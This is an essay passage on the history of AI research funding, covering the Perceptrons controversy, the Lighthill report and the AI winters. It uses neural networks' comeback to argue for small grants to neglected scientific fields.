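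Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, found this story too simple. Specialists at the time disagreed about what the proofs meant for more complicated networks. In his view, the book came to look decisive because symbolic AI was becoming established and its leaders had gained authority and control over money. After neural network research revived, researchers rewrote the history again.

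The dates support him, since some of the main groups had turned to other work before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to adaptive filters, which remove noise from signals, and a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had begun to build a robot with symbolic methods. Both groups already knew from their own failed attempts that networks with several layers were hard to train.

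Olazaran's method also favours his conclusion. His doctoral thesis on the same dispute, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), starts from the principle that technical superiority cannot explain why one side wins a scientific controversy, because the controversy determines what counts as superior. Someone who starts there will naturally find that money and authority mattered. But the limit on simple perceptrons is a theorem, and it would have discouraged investors regardless of who controlled the grants.

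Funding did make the field unusually dependent on a few people's opinions. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford without formal competitive review. Papert later wrote a mock fairy tale about the rivalry, in which a jealous "artificial" sister wants Lord DARPA's treasure for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her "natural" sister. The tale appears in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*.

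### The Lighthill report

Symbolic AI soon had its own critics. In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI as an outsider. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from specialists. Lighthill approved of advanced automation in industry and of computer models that helped biologists and psychologists understand the brain. He saw little value in work meant to link the two, such as building general-purpose robots, and thought its progress even more disappointing than progress in the other two areas.

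Agar (2020) showed in *What is science for?* that the council gave him a preliminary steer, so he was not entirely free to reach his own view. The main target was Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain.

The Lighthill report helped destroy confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain planned no other major programme until 1982. The collapse hurt some neighbouring work more than the rest. Lighthill had recommended that automation belong with engineering and brain models with biology, so both had other departments to defend them. Research that connected the two had no department to defend it, so it was the easiest to cut.

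Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter, which Agar found among his papers, that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. But a month earlier, two other experts had called for a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory was in poor condition. One of them was Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

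Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, disputes popular accounts, including Wikipedia's, that AI as a whole entered a "winter" in 1974. Haigh found that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while its parent computing association grew much more slowly. Membership measures interest rather than money, and famous laboratories did lose some of their easy funding. But Congress had ordered ARPA in 1973 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, so Lighthill's opinion was at most one of several reasons for that loss.

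Haigh places the real AI winter at the end of the 1980s, after a boom in expert systems. These programs applied rules taken from interviews with specialists, for example to diagnose infections. Companies and governments invested heavily in them in the early 1980s but then largely lost interest, and the approach was neglected in the 1990s.

### How neural networks survived

Research on neural networks attracted little support while expert systems were in favour. It revived after 1986 but declined again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods often worked better. A few groups kept going. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme under Geoffrey Hinton that brought neural network researchers together and cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students trained a network called AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by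 a wide margin. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

Neural network research could recover so fast because it had few assets that could decay. Its main results were in print. It needed no specimens or observatories, and it got its chips from the computer games industry and its images from the internet. A few dozen people who knew how to train networks were enough to teach others.

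More money in the 1970s probably would not have brought today's AI much sooner either. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most 160 million a second, so it would have needed about a century. Better-funded researchers might have popularised backpropagation a decade earlier, and smaller networks could have done useful work, as they did in the 1990s when they read handwritten cheques for banks. But funders who neglected neural networks in 1975 probably lost less than the field's later success suggests.

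### Fields that nobody misses

People who defend unfashionable fields often cite neural networks. The example is biased because people remember neglected fields that later succeeded and seldom discuss those that shrank for lack of good ideas.

In machine translation, by contrast, the approach that lost funding was mostly a dead end. In 1966 an American committee reported that the field had made disappointing progress, and federal funding largely stopped. Researchers at the time were writing translation rules by hand. Computers now translate very well, but they learned to do so from huge collections of text, first with statistical methods and then with neural networks. Funders may have been right to stop supporting the hand-written rules, even though the goal was reachable.

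Suppose funders abandon 100 small fields, of which 90 are exhausted and 10 still have promise. Three of the promising fields get other support and eventually succeed. A historian who studies only those three will conclude that funders were always wrong, although they were right about 90 of the 100. Studying only the successes also hides seven of the funders' mistakes, because research in the other promising fields ended before it could show results, and nobody knows what it would have found.

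A funder cannot tell in advance which ten fields to save, but it could keep a small group going in every field. Funding 100 groups at £0.5 million each would cost £50 million a year, which is half a per cent of a yearly budget the size of UK Research and Innovation's. Over 20 years the total would be £1 billion. If this saved the seven fields that would otherwise have died, each would need to be worth about £143 million on average to repay the cost. Seven modest successes might not be worth that much, but one discovery as useful as neural networks would repay the full £1 billion many times over.

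This argument supports small grants for neglected fields more than it supports restoring them to their former size. It also fits some fields better than others, since half a million pounds a year can support a few theorists but is too little to run a particle accelerator. Farmers and conservationists need taxonomists' identifications every year, which justifies grants for taxonomy even without a dramatic comeback.

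### Which fields would be hard to rebuild now

Of the fields now under pressure, those that depend on long records have the most to lose. At Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, scientists have grown wheat on the Broadbalk field since 1843 and stored samples of the crop and soil. In 2005 researchers extracted fungal DNA from the old samples and found that the balance between two wheat diseases had followed changes in air pollution since the 1840s. No new experiment could replace those samples. Ecologists and earth scientists who run shorter series also risk losing records they cannot recreate. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has cut funding for both biology and the geosciences by more than a fifth since 2024.

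Specialists in fungi, lichens and small invertebrates are also hard to replace, because Britain had so few left to train successors. AI can identify many common species from photographs, which may reduce the need for experts to do routine identification. But these models are trained on specimens that experts have named, so they are least reliable for the groups that have lost their experts.

The British Pharmacological Society worries about losing people who understand exactly how a drug's effects change with dose. A university could train more of them in about ten years if it kept some of its current teachers. Particle physics and radio astronomy would take longer to recover, because a country that closes an instrument or leaves an international experiment may lose the engineers as well as the machine.

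Mathematics is easier to restart because its results stay in libraries and the work needs little equipment. But it still depends on people who can teach difficult theories, and a gap of one generation could leave some theories with no living expert. AI tutors might help, though nobody has yet used one to revive a theory that had no experts left.

The areas of computer science that have lost posts to AI specialists are probably the best placed to recover. Companies employ thousands of people who work on databases, graphics and programming languages, so a university that wanted to rebuild a group in one of these areas could hire from them, if it could match their salaries.
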